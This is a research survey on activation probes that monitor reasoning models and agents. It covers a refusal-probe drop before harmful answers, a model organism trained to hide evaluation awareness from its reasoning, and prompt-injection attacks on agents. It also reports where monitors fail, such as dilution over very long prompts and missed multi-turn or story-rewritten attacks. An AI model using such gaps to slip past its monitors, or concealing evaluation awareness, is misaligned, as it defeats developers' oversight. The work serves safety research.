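*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) compared ways of pooling activations over the reasoning. According to the abstract of an earlier version, probes using average pooling or only the last token were close to random, while maximum pooling reached an AUROC of 0.95. If that had been right, averaging activations over a trace would have lost almost all the information about the coming answer.

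The revised version corrects this. Averaged over seven models and four kinds of training data, AUROC was 0.925 with maximum pooling, 0.913 with average pooling and 0.720 with the last token. The old average-pooling result came from rounding. The probe compared a score for each class, and these scores were in the thousands but differed by only about 1. The researchers had stored them in bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by keeping few digits. Around 2,000, neighbouring values in this format are 8 apart, so scores of 2,003 and 2,001.5 both become 2,000 and the difference between the classes is lost. With a more precise format, the same kind of probe worked.

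Even the corrected figures don't isolate the effect of maximum pooling, because the probes differed in other ways. The maximum-pooled probe applied a small neural network to each token at 12 to 14 layers, took the highest value of each output over the trace, and combined the layers. It had 46 to 86 million parameters and was not linear. The average-pooled and last-token probes both used a simpler statistical classifier at every layer, so only the comparison between those two keeps the type of probe fixed.

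That comparison depends strongly on the text used to train the probes. The researchers trained them on four kinds of text, but always tested how well they predicted whether the model would give a harmful answer to prompts from WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless requests. The table shows AUROC averaged over the seven models.

| Training text | Last token | Average pooling | Maximum pooling |
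|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own prompts and reasoning | 0.855 | 0.954 | 0.960 |
| Ordinary chat messages | 0.787 | 0.924 | 0.940 |
| Conversations inside a template | 0.705 | 0.931 | 0.921 |
| Replies alone inside a template | 0.533 | 0.844 | 0.878 |

The templates introduced the text as possibly harmful and ended with "The above content is". At that token the model is about to judge someone else's text, while at the end of its own reasoning it is about to answer. A probe trained on the template's last token is therefore applied to a token with a different purpose, much like the probes moved between a request and the template tokens after it. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, the last-token probes trained on replies alone scored 0.395 and 0.353, so their rankings were partly reversed. Average pooling lost much less from the same change of training text, probably because it doesn't depend on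 a single token.

Much of the last-token probes' poor average performance thus came from failing to transfer. Position may not be the only cause, because training on a model's own reasoning also supplied labels for its actual answers. The exceptions were the two Gemma 4 models, whose last-token probes did better when trained on templated conversations (AUROC 0.856 for the smaller model and 0.798 for the larger) than on the models' own reasoning (0.837 and 0.712).

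### Comparing the single-token results

The table shows the main differences between the studies. F1, accuracy and AUROC measure different things, so scores are comparable only within a study.

| | Chan and colleagues | Boppana and colleagues | Chrabąszcz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Safe or unsafe answer | Final choice of A, B, C or D | Harmful or harmless answer |
| Models | Five, 7B to 32B | DeepSeek-R1, 671B | Seven, 4B to 32B |
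| Single-token probe | Logistic regression at the last layer | Linear classifier at the best layer | Statistical classifier combining all layers |
| Training positions | Ends of sentences in the reasoning | Throughout the text | Last token of four kinds of text |
| Single-token score | F1 of 69.1 (guessing: 27.0) | 31.85% accuracy (random labels: 28.24%) | AUROC of 0.533 to 0.855 |
| Pooled score | Not tested | 87.98% accuracy | AUROC of 0.844 to 0.960 |
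| One probe or several | New probes, and one moved to earlier sentences | One per layer, used at every position | One, run along the whole trace |

The results of Chan and colleagues and of Chrabąszcz and colleagues agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both studies, a single-token probe trained on the model's own reasoning predicted harmful answers fairly well. Chan and colleagues never tested pooling, so their result doesn't rule out that pooled probes would do better.

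The result for answer letters is harder to reconcile with these, probably mostly because the probes predict different things. A harmful request affects the subject and tone of the whole trace, so many tokens may contain clues to whether the model will refuse. The letter B has no such connection to the subject, and a token in the middle of a sentence about tax law need not contain it, since a later token can retrieve the answer through attention. The probes also read different tokens. Chan and colleagues used only the ends of sentences, where the activations may summarize what the model has just worked out, while the linear probe for letters was applied to every kind of token.

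None of these studies changed one factor at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown. It would help to train a properly tuned linear probe to predict R1's answer letters at sentence ends only. If the probe still failed, the choice of target would be the more likely cause of the disagreement, and if it worked, the choice of tokens would explain much of it. Neither result would explain why training on a model's own reasoning, usually an advantage, is a disadvantage for the Gemma models.

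### Does the probe know more than the text?

Boppana and colleagues compared their attention probes with a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the same partial traces. On MMLU questions, the probes could predict R1's answer near the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could. On the harder GPQA questions, both improved gradually and at similar rates. The researchers call the reasoning in the easy cases performative because the model keeps writing as if undecided.

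However, the researchers told the monitor not to solve the question and to withhold a prediction until the text showed a clear preference. R1 answers most MMLU questions correctly, so a capable model could often have predicted R1's answer from the question alone. The gap is good evidence that the reasoning conceals which answer the model is leaning toward, but it doesn't show that predicting the answer requires activations.

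Chrabąszcz and colleagues also found that probes predicted harmful answers better than language-model judges did. The best of three judges had an AUROC between 0.750 and 0.878, depending on the model it was judging. But the judges received only the reasoning, while the probes also used activations over the prompt, so some of the probes' advantage may have come from access to the request.

A better test uses cases in which the reasoning is misleading. In 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, a safety classifier gave the reasoning and the answer different labels. Chrabąszcz and colleagues collected 508 harmful answers that followed reasoning labelled safe. With a threshold that flagged 5% of safe answers, the maximum-pooled probe caught 38.4% of them. Guessing would be expected to catch 5%, so the probe detects something that the classifier misses in the reasoning. But it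 still misses most of these answers, which are the ones a developer would most want a probe to catch.

The shape of a probe's scores over time may help a little. The researchers ran the maximum-pooled probe along each trace, keeping the highest values so far, and summarised the resulting curve by features such as its slope, peaks and final value. A second classifier trained on these features caught 42.1% of the misleading cases, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Across the 112 combinations of model, training set and test set, the second classifier added an average of 21.7 percentage points of AUROC where the original probe scored below 0.70, and nothing where the original probe scored 0.80 or more. It is mainly useful when a probe has transferred badly to new data, and it needs its own labelled traces.

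### When the decision forms

Before a model has decided on its final answer, a probe can only forecast that answer from the prompt and the partial reasoning. The timing of the decision therefore limits how early any probe can work, whether a developer moves an existing probe to an earlier point or trains a new one there.

On easy questions, a model can settle on its answer at the start of its reasoning. Boppana and colleagues' probe was at least 90% confident from the first reasoning step to the last in 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces. R1 reconsidered or changed direction less than half as often in these traces as in the others (0.020 times per step against 0.045). Ending the reasoning as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence preserved 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens.

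Mendi and Bent found that the decision appeared much later in their conversation task. They trained new probes at four points in Qwen3-8B's reasoning. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the trace, AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.68, barely above the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the words of the conversation. At the end it was 0.976. They then fine-tuned the same model to decide without reasoning, and a probe on the prompt reached 0.997 before the model had written anything. Qwen3-8B can therefore represent such a decision in its activations early, but normally doesn't when it reasons.

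The jump at the end could partly reflect the written text, because the last sentences of the reasoning probably state the decision and the comparison classifier never saw them. Mendi and Bent warn that a probe at the end of the reasoning may recover what the model has just written. The experiment used only 196 examples and four positions, too few to tell whether the change came gradually over the last quarter or in one sentence.

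As the model's decision became easier to predict, other information became harder to read. Mendi and Bent trained probes to identify why a conversation might need help, for example because someone had made a factual error or needed a definition. Accuracy over the five categories fell from 50.6% before the reasoning to 33.5% after it, where chance is 20% and probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 29%. A monitor meant to identify the kind of situation the model has recognised may therefore have to read the prompt, even if the end of the reasoning is the best place to predict the model's action.

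Results can differ depending on whether researchers measure progress through a reasoning trace in tokens or percentages. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that predictions of mathematical errors were nearly as good after 5% of the trace as after all of it, while predictions of harmful answers kept improving. When they counted tokens instead, predictions of harm stopped improving after about 1,000 tokens, while predictions of mathematical errors were still improving at 4,000. The harm traces were mostly short and of similar length, but the mathematical traces varied greatly, so 5% could be 21 tokens in one and 129 in another. A live monitor can count tokens but usually can't determine what percentage of the trace they represent.

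Some outcomes may be barely predictable early on. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, studied reasoning traces that never finish. They gave 200 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, to a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. On 76 of them, the model was still reasoning after 10,000 tokens, and it almost never got those right. They trained a separate probe at each of nine points between tokens 50 and 300 to predict which traces would finish.

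AUROC ranged from 0.561 to 0.615, and even these low scores are probably inflated. Oladri and colleagues replaced any score below 0.5 with 1 minus the score because they considered a probe's sign arbitrary. But training on labelled examples determines the sign, so getting it wrong should count as an error. Each test set contained only about 25 traces that finished and 15 that didn't, so random scores would average about 0.58 if the rule was applied to each set separately. The probes beat a baseline that used only word repetition, token counts and the model's uncertainty by an average of 0.035, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). There may be a weak early signal, but it could not justify stopping a trace.

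Even a well-founded forecast made midway through the reasoning can be wrong. Yin and colleagues, for example, found that refusal scores can stay high through most of the reasoning and fall sharply in its last few tokens.

### Reading the stage of reasoning

Activations also contain information about how far the reasoning has progressed. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), Sun, Dong and colleagues asked three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to solve school mathematics problems in numbered steps. For each step, they trained a linear probe on the activations just before the "Step" markers to distinguish that step from all the others. In the version trained for chat, the probes for each of the first five steps became highly accurate in the deeper layers.

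To test whether the model was only representing the required format, the researchers repeated the test with a prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking but set no format. They applied the original probes unchanged at natural breaks, such as the ends of paragraphs or list items. At the best layer for each step, accuracy was between 0.83 and 0.93, compared with an average of 0.59 for probes trained on shuffled labels. About 65% of the free responses used "Step" markers anyway, but the probes worked about as well on the rest. The directions that identified the steps still worked even though the activations had changed considerably, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.41 between the two formats.

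Some probes transfer less well between formats. Mendi and Bent trained a probe on three-line conversations to detect the decision to speak, and it performed near chance on complete conversations. A newly trained probe could still detect the decision in the complete conversations. Probes for the stage of a solution may transfer more easily because the model has to keep track of the stage in any format.

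The step probes transfer between formats but not between stages, because each was trained to respond to one step and reject the others. Sun and colleagues trained new classifiers on different parts of the trace to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Activations from the first two steps gave an average AUROC of 0.61 across layers. Features from the last step and the point just before the final answer gave 0.83, with a peak of 0.87 at layer 29.

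Because each reasoning step occupies its own region of activation space, a safety probe applied along the trace could raise false alarms even if its direction remains useful. If all the scores shift substantially at each new step, the threshold has to change with the stage of the reasoning. A step probe could help identify that stage. Sun and colleagues did not test safety probes, so the size of this shift is unknown.

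## The step from reasoning to answer or action

The biggest change of phase comes when the model stops reasoning and begins its answer or calls a tool. Only a few template tokens separate the two phases, but everything the user sees and everything an agent does comes after them. A monitor that scores the reasoning is useful only if its scores predict the answer or action.

### The refusal cliff

Yin and colleagues studied why reasoning models often comply with harmful requests. They trained a logistic regression probe to predict refusal and called its output probability the refusal score. Half of the 256 training examples were refusals of harmful prompts from AdvBench, identified by phrases such as "I'm sorry" near the start of the reply. The other half were ordinary answers to harmless prompts from UltraChat. For each example, they fed the model the prompt, the reasoning and the closing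 template tokens, and gave the probe the last layer's activation at the final token. The probe's validation accuracy was above 95%.

Yin and colleagues studied five models trained with reinforcement learning, including QwQ, Qwen3-Thinking and Phi-4-Reasoning, and five distilled models, three from DeepSeek and two RealSafe-R1 models with extra safety training. In models that often gave harmful answers, the refusal score on harmful prompts rose gradually and levelled off during the reasoning, then fell abruptly at the closing tokens, a drop the researchers call the refusal cliff. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which are safer, showed little or no drop. The plateau in the unsafe models was about as high as in safer models of the same family, so the researchers concluded that the unsafe models intend to refuse but something suppresses that intention at the last moment.

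The drop was larger in deeper layers, which could mean that the suppression builds up with depth. But the researchers describe training a probe only at the last layer. If they also used that probe at the other layers, it may have worked less well there, which could also explain the difference.

### Removing attention heads

The closing tokens are the same in every conversation, so attention must bring in whatever makes the refusal score drop. To find the heads responsible, Yin and colleagues applied the probe separately to each head's output at those tokens. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the score.

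Setting the output of 10% of the heads to zero more than doubled the refusal score at the last token. Removing 3% brought the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, below 10%. On two benchmarks, the unmodified distilled Llama model had rates of 32.0% and 19.0%, and the unmodified distilled Qwen model had rates of 31.2% and 38.0%.

This is good evidence that the drop matters for behaviour, because the heads were chosen for lowering the probe's score and removing them made the models refuse more. It is much weaker evidence that the models had intended to refuse during the plateau. A model without that intention might also start refusing after losing heads that favour compliance, just as adding a refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests. Yin and colleagues did not report how often the altered models refused harmless requests, or the effect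 of removing the same number of random heads. They warn that removing heads can damage other abilities and that models can partly compensate for the loss.

They also used the size of the cliff to choose data for safety training. Fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000, reduced attack success on the first benchmark to 5.0% for the Llama model and 3.0% for the Qwen model. Training on all the examples reduced it to 2.5% and 1.0%. There was no comparison to 700 random examples, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from selecting by the cliff.

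### What the plateau measures

Yin and colleagues trained the probe at the last of the closing tokens, where its score is low, and applied it without retraining to the other positions, where its score forms a high plateau. A change in encoding at the closing tokens is therefore a poor explanation for the cliff. The plateau needs checking with a retrained probe, but they did not report one trained on reasoning tokens.

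The plateau may reflect recognised harm. Every refusal in the training data followed a harmful prompt and every ordinary answer followed a harmless one, so the probe could have learned a mixture of harmfulness and refusal, which have separate directions at the end of the prompt. Refusal must strongly influence the score at the last closing token, since harmful requests that the model is about to answer score low there. In the middle of reasoning about a dangerous request, harmfulness alone might be enough for a high score. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2026) describes models that first recognise that a request is harmful and then override that judgement later in their reasoning.

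A general shift in the scores could also produce a plateau and a cliff. Yin and colleagues found the cliff on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, but this does not necessarily rule out a general shift, because a probability already near zero has little room to fall. In the invented example below, every raw score (w·h + b) is 4 points higher during the reasoning than at the last closing token.

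| Case | Raw score in reasoning | Refusal score in reasoning | Raw score at the end | Refusal score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 7 | 0.999 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Harmful, answered | 2 | 0.88 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Harmless, answered | −2 | 0.12 | −6 | 0.002 |

All three raw scores fall by the same amount, but only the second row appears to drop sharply. A plot of the raw scores would show whether this had happened.

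The best evidence for a real intention to refuse comes from another test by Yin and colleagues. When they cut the reasoning short by inserting the closing tokens early, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often. So at least sometimes, the models would have refused if they had answered sooner. But Mendi and Bent found that interrupting a model can itself change its behaviour, so this test doesn't settle the question either.

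### Refused and answered requests compared directly

A cleaner test would compare harmful requests that a model refuses with harmful requests that it answers, so that harmfulness alone can't separate the two groups. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, made this comparison for Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They analysed harmful and harmless prompts separately and labelled each trace by whether the final answer was a refusal. At each point in the reasoning, they calculated

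J = ‖μ_R − μ_C‖² / (total variance within the two groups)

where μ_R and μ_C are the average last-layer activations for refusals and for compliant answers. J was high at the first token of the reasoning, fell through the middle and rose again at the end. So the middle of the reasoning, where Yin and colleagues found a high plateau, is where refusals and compliant answers were hardest to distinguish by this measure.

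That fits the view that the plateau reflects harmfulness, but J can fall even if a probe would still work. Suppose the activations have 100 dimensions, the two groups' averages are 3 units apart, and the variance in every direction is 1. If the variance doubles in the 99 directions perpendicular to the line joining the averages, J falls by about half, but a probe along that line separates the groups as well as before. The middle of the reasoning covers many subjects, so its activations may well be more varied. Ri and colleagues trained probes at the first reasoning token and at points in the prompt, but their main results include no probes trained in the middle of the reasoning. Two of their four models also come from the Phi and Qwen3 families, in which Yin and colleagues saw little or no cliff.

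Ri and colleagues' newly trained probes predicted at the first reasoning token whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. A classifier given only the token itself did little better than chance. Ri and colleagues therefore found useful information about the answer well before the answer began, as did Chan and colleagues, who predicted safe answers from earlier reasoning.

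A different probe can put the drop somewhere else. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, studied the three distilled DeepSeek models that Yin and colleagues used. They took refusal directions from the matching chat models and averaged the scores over all layers. On harmful prompts, the reasoning models' scores were close to the chat models' scores until the end of the prompt, then fell sharply at the first generated token, at the start of the reasoning and long before the plateau ends.

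The comparison is slightly unfair to the reasoning models. A chat model's first token begins its answer, which may well be a refusal, whereas a reasoning model's first token begins its reasoning and is usually "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model later refuses. If a direction partly represents words of refusal, the activation along it would be lower at a reasoning model's first token whether or not the model went on to refuse. The first token does affect the outcome, though. Making the distilled Llama model start with one safety-related word, such as "Safety", lowered its attack success rate from 37.4% to 4.5%. The same change lowered the smaller Qwen model's rate from 49.2% to 20.1%.

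### Evaluation awareness that the model doesn't mention

A model might recognise while reading a prompt that it is being tested, leave this out of its reasoning, and still act on it in the answer. It is hard to check whether a probe can detect this, because nobody knows which prompts the model has recognised as tests. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, got around this by training a model to reveal it. (A model organism is a model deliberately given some property so that researchers can study it.)

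They first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training on edited examples taught the model not to mention evaluations or the symbol in its reasoning. With a system prompt stating that it belonged to this family, the model added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers to MMLU questions and 14.8% of its answers to WildChat, a set of real user conversations. When the prompt also stated that the model was not being evaluated, the rate was below 1% on all 14 datasets tested.

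The symbol is a narrower label than it may seem. It mostly followed exam-like questions and appeared in only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench's harmful requests, even though the original model more often remarked, when given those requests, that the user might be testing it.

Donnelly and colleagues trained ten linear probes on the original model and ran them on the new one at 11 positions. The probes did best at the last token before the reasoning. The table gives AUROCs for the strongest probe at that token, which they had trained on points where the original model was about to say that it was being tested. EvalAwareBench and Triggers contain prompts with added hints of a test, and BBH contains hard reasoning problems.

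| Prompts | Before reasoning | Start of reasoning | 25% | 50% | 75% | End of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.640 | 0.506 | 0.531 | 0.542 | 0.677 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.929 | 0.526 | 0.566 | 0.642 | 0.629 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 | 0.469 | 0.412 | 0.384 | 0.520 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.578 | 0.526 | 0.507 | 0.440 | 0.494 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.609 | 0.516 | 0.519 | 0.491 | 0.575 |

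Even the best median is unimpressive, because 12 directions unrelated to evaluation, with layers chosen in the same way, had a 95th-percentile score of 0.692 before the reasoning. The high scores on BBH are also suspect, because its prompts begin with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Of the four sets, only WildChat gives reasonably convincing evidence of a signal before the reasoning.

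Two other methods also worked best at that position: the lens from the study of Claude's common format, which reached a median of 0.717, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations, which reached 0.632. So linear probes are not the only method that gives weaker results during the reasoning.

The decline has two plausible explanations. The middle of the reasoning may not contain the information, since the model can attend to the prompt when it writes the symbol. Or the model may represent the information there in a way that the original model's probes can't detect, especially after training that suppressed thoughts about evaluation in that phase. A probe trained on the new model's own reasoning could help distinguish these explanations, but Donnelly and colleagues avoided this because they wanted their probes to contain no information about the symbol's new meaning.

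### Predicting an agent's next action

For an agent, the most important boundary is the tool call, because the agent may have already sent an email or deleted a file by the time a monitor reads the result. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested three ways of detecting harmful behaviour before it happens, and all three results were negative.

The first used a direction that separated a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from its base model with an AUROC of 1.000. Its score never crossed the alarm threshold in 143 contexts just before the assistant's turn, or in 342 cases where the model then continued an unsafe course of action. The alarm was therefore useless at that threshold, but these counts don't measure whether the direction still ranked the cases correctly.

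In the second, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B the beginning of an unsafe response and trained probes on its last token. The probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained in one subject area and tested in another showed no improvement in five of six combinations.

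The third study used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model can commit blackmail through a tool. The directions were meaningful, but two versions of the scenario with the same opening had indistinguishable activations until their text first differed. This has to be true of any standard language model, so no probe can tell the versions apart before that point. Steering with the emotion directions also looked less specific when the researchers compared it with steering along directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

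Labels can hide the same problem. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* reports an AUROC of 0.998 for a probe on a computer-using agent, but the label recorded only whether the screen contained a place for an attacker's text, not whether the agent had detected malicious instructions.

### Training on the act instead of the situation

Choosing better training examples can restore some of a probe's lost predictive power. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or calendar entry. Across 280 AgentDojo cases, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made an unsafe tool call in 141 and resisted the attack in 99. The other 40 cases contained no attack.

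Sinha first trained a probe to separate the unsafe cases from all the others. Before the tool call, it flagged all 141 unsafe cases, but also all 99 cases in which the model resisted the attack. The probe had learned mainly to detect attacks. Its AUROC was 1.000 for distinguishing resisted attacks from clean cases, but only 0.672 for predicting which attacks would succeed.

Sinha then trained the same kind of probe on attacked cases only, with successful attacks as positives and resisted ones as negatives. Its AUROC for predicting success rose to 0.763, and a logistic regression reached 0.853. All these predictions used activations from the two steps before the tool call. The first probe's poor result was therefore partly due to its training data. The same may be true of some of Fomin and colleagues' results, though Sinha did not rerun their experiments. The refusal probe has a similar weakness,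 because its training data included no harmful requests that the model answered.

A classifier using word frequencies in the visible text reached 0.855, so the improved prediction did not depend on access to activations. When Sinha tested on user tasks left out of training, the logistic probe scored 0.795 and the text classifier 0.780. On other styles of attack, the logistic probe fell to 0.572, while the simpler probe still scored 0.756. Asking the model how likely it was to comply gave only 0.615.

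The first kind of training also affected models differently. In Mistral-7B, the probe predicted successful attacks fairly well (0.835) but ranked resisted attacks below clean cases (0.282). In OLMo-2-7B, it detected both attacks and their success. Developers therefore can't assume that the same training set will produce the same kind of monitor on another model.

### How much can be known before the act

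Even a perfect probe couldn't predict an answer that is not yet determined. To estimate how settled refusals are, Ri and colleagues sampled eight reasoning traces for each prompt, cut each trace at several points, and sampled eight final answers from every cut. If a share q of the answers are refusals, then 4q(1 − q) is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they are evenly split. The average of this measure was below 0.2 after the first 20% of the reasoning. An average of 0.19 would result if every cut had a 95% chance of leading to its more likely outcome, or if most cuts always led to one outcome and a minority were evenly split. For refusals in these models, a probe applied early in the reasoning can therefore in principle be accurate most of the time.

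Agents are harder to predict because they receive new information between actions. No activation can reveal whether an attack will succeed if the attack is on a web page the agent has not yet opened. Lasting conditions are easier to detect. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.989 for predicting an agent's failure in a simulated household three steps ahead, perhaps because an agent that has lost track of its goal tends not to recover it. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* found that high activation along a direction for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) marked a lasting state and did not necessarily mean that the next action would be an exploit. Adding the model's uncertainty and the context of the decision improved predictions of the next step.

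A high harm score during the reasoning is therefore a reason to check what comes next, even if the model seems about to refuse. A high refusal score at that point is weak evidence that the answer will be safe, because the models with a refusal cliff had high refusal scores shortly before giving harmful answers.

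## Combining many tokens and layers into one score

Developers usually can't know in advance which token a probe should read. A harmful request may take up ten tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, and an agent may sabotage its task at any of a hundred steps. Developers therefore score many tokens and pool the scores. The standard deception probe, for example, averages them over a reply. On very long inputs, a probe can catch nearly every attack or almost none, depending on the pooling method.

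### Pooling formulas

Let sₜ = w·hₜ + b be the probe's score at token t of a text with n tokens. Four methods combine these scores without any further training:

mean: S = (1/n) · Σₜ sₜ

maximum: S = maxₜ sₜ

exponential moving average: S = maxₜ Eₜ, where Eₜ = α·sₜ + (1 − α)·Eₜ₋₁ and E₀ = 0

maximum of rolling means: S = maxₜ (sₜ₋ₖ₊₁ + … + sₜ) / k

The last two smooth the scores before taking the highest value. The moving average gives recent tokens more weight, with α setting how quickly the weight drops for older ones. The rolling mean gives the last k tokens equal weight.

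Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens. Ten belong to a harmful request and score 5, and the other 9,990 score 0. The mean is 0.005 and the maximum is 5. If a harmless prompt of the same length has one stray token that scores 6, its maximum is 6, so any threshold on the maximum that flags the harmful prompt also flags the harmless one. The table adds the two smoothed methods, with α = 0.5 and k = 10, and a second attack whose ten tokens are far apart.

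| Method | Attack, ten tokens together | Attack, ten tokens scattered | Harmless, one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0006 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Moving average | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Rolling means work best when the harmful tokens are together, since any threshold between 0.6 and 5 separates the two prompts. If the harmful tokens are scattered, only the mean ranks the attack above the harmless prompt. That ranking is easily reversed, because a harmless prompt whose tokens average just 0.01 would score higher than either attack. Stray high scores can also be common. In Doda's test, the maximum flagged every harmless XSTest prompt.

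Attention pooling learns which tokens to count. It has one or more heads, and each head h has a query vector q that sets the weight of a token and a value vector v that sets its score:

attention: S = Σₕ Σₜ aₕₜ · (vₕ·yₜ), where aₕₜ = exp(qₕ·yₜ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)

Here yₜ is the activation, sometimes after a small network has transformed it. Each head's weights add up to 1, so attention is a weighted mean and, like the plain mean, can dilute a signal in a long text. Suppose a single head has q·y = 5 on the ten harmful tokens and 0 on the rest, with value scores of 5 and 0 as before. In a 100-token prompt, the harmful tokens get 94% of the weight and S is 4.7. In a 10,000-token prompt, they get 13% and S is 0.65. With 900,000 tokens, S is 0.008. A head that puts most of its weight on the harmful tokens in its training prompts can therefore miss the same request in a much longer prompt.

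MultiMax, a design from Google DeepMind, avoids this by replacing each head's weighted mean with a maximum:

MultiMax: S = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ·yₜ)

Learned weights don't always beat simple rules. EleutherAI compared pooling methods on two small Gemma models. Averaging over tokens beat reading the last token on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another. Attention probes, which learn the weights, mostly did about as well as the better of the two. An attention probe with a strong enough preference for late positions is equivalent to a last-token probe. But on the second collection, attention probes did not clearly match or beat last-token probes, so training may not find the best solution a design allows.

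Some probes pool the activations first and score the result. With a linear probe, averaging the activations before scoring gives the same result as averaging the scores. Taking the maximum first can change the result, because taking the largest value of each coordinate separately produces a vector that the model never computed at any token. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that pooling activations with this maximum made probes on OpenAI's GPT-4o worse.

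### Short training prompts and very long inputs

Google DeepMind ran into the length problem while building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared probe designs that all read the same layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most were trained on 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks (fewer than 10,000 tokens each), 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns.

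The long harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made them by adding whole code repositories before or after ordinary coding requests. They built long attacks in a similar way, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points, then used short validation prompts to choose the best run and set its threshold. To set the threshold, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The table shows the errors on long prompts.

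| Design | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention, used with MultiMax | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling means of attention | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Trained with rolling means, used with MultiMax | 1.73% | 1.85% |
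| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.76% | 1.72% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% |

In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks and flagged no long harmless prompts, which is what dilution would produce. Yet they introduce MultiMax to fix the opposite problem, attention probes that raise too many false alarms on long inputs. MultiMax removed the dilution but raised far more false alarms, as one would expect from the example with the stray token. With 20 heads it flagged most harmless prompts, perhaps because each extra head adds another maximum that a stray token can set off. Results for designs that use MultiMax also varied widely between training runs, so an unlucky run may explain part of the 20-head result.

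The researchers selected the design with rolling means for further tests. It computes an attention-weighted mean inside each window of ten tokens and takes the highest:

S = maxₜ (Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ), where j runs over the ten tokens that end at t

Here aⱼ is a token's attention weight and vⱼ is its value score. A head now has to pick out the important ones from only ten tokens, however long the prompt is.

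AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, also produced a good design. It started from an attention probe and arrived at something like MultiMax by itself. But the search used feedback from some long prompts, so the design's low errors on long prompts are less surprising than those of the rolling means.

Training on long prompts fixed the plain attention probe as well as a better pooling rule did, but it cost 22 times as much because activations for million-token prompts don't fit in the training hardware's memory. The better pooling rule is therefore the cheaper solution for a company that retrains probes often. On a set of public classification tasks where training and test data were alike, attention probes did as well as any other design.

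The selected probe solved the length problem, but it still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21% on the same prompts. The overall ranking of designs also depends on the weight given to missed attacks. When the researchers cut that weight to a fifth of its usual value, the plain attention probe came third overall, even though it missed 92% of long attacks.

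### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Probes and language models make different errors at very different prices. The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier, so Kramár and colleagues combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- S ≤ τ₁: treat the prompt as harmless
- τ₁ < S < τ₂: ask the language model
- S ≥ τ₂: treat the prompt as an attack

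With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, and it could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. At the setting with the lowest error, the cascade sent 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main text and about 3% according to an appendix. Sending more prompts than that increased the error. The gains are uncertain, since most of the confidence intervals overlap.

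Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the cyber-misuse probes Google has put in user-facing versions of Gemini, though those probes might not use the design selected in the study. The study covers only users' inputs, so it doesn't show how well any of these designs would work on a model's reasoning or answers.

### A follow-up question as a standard read-out point

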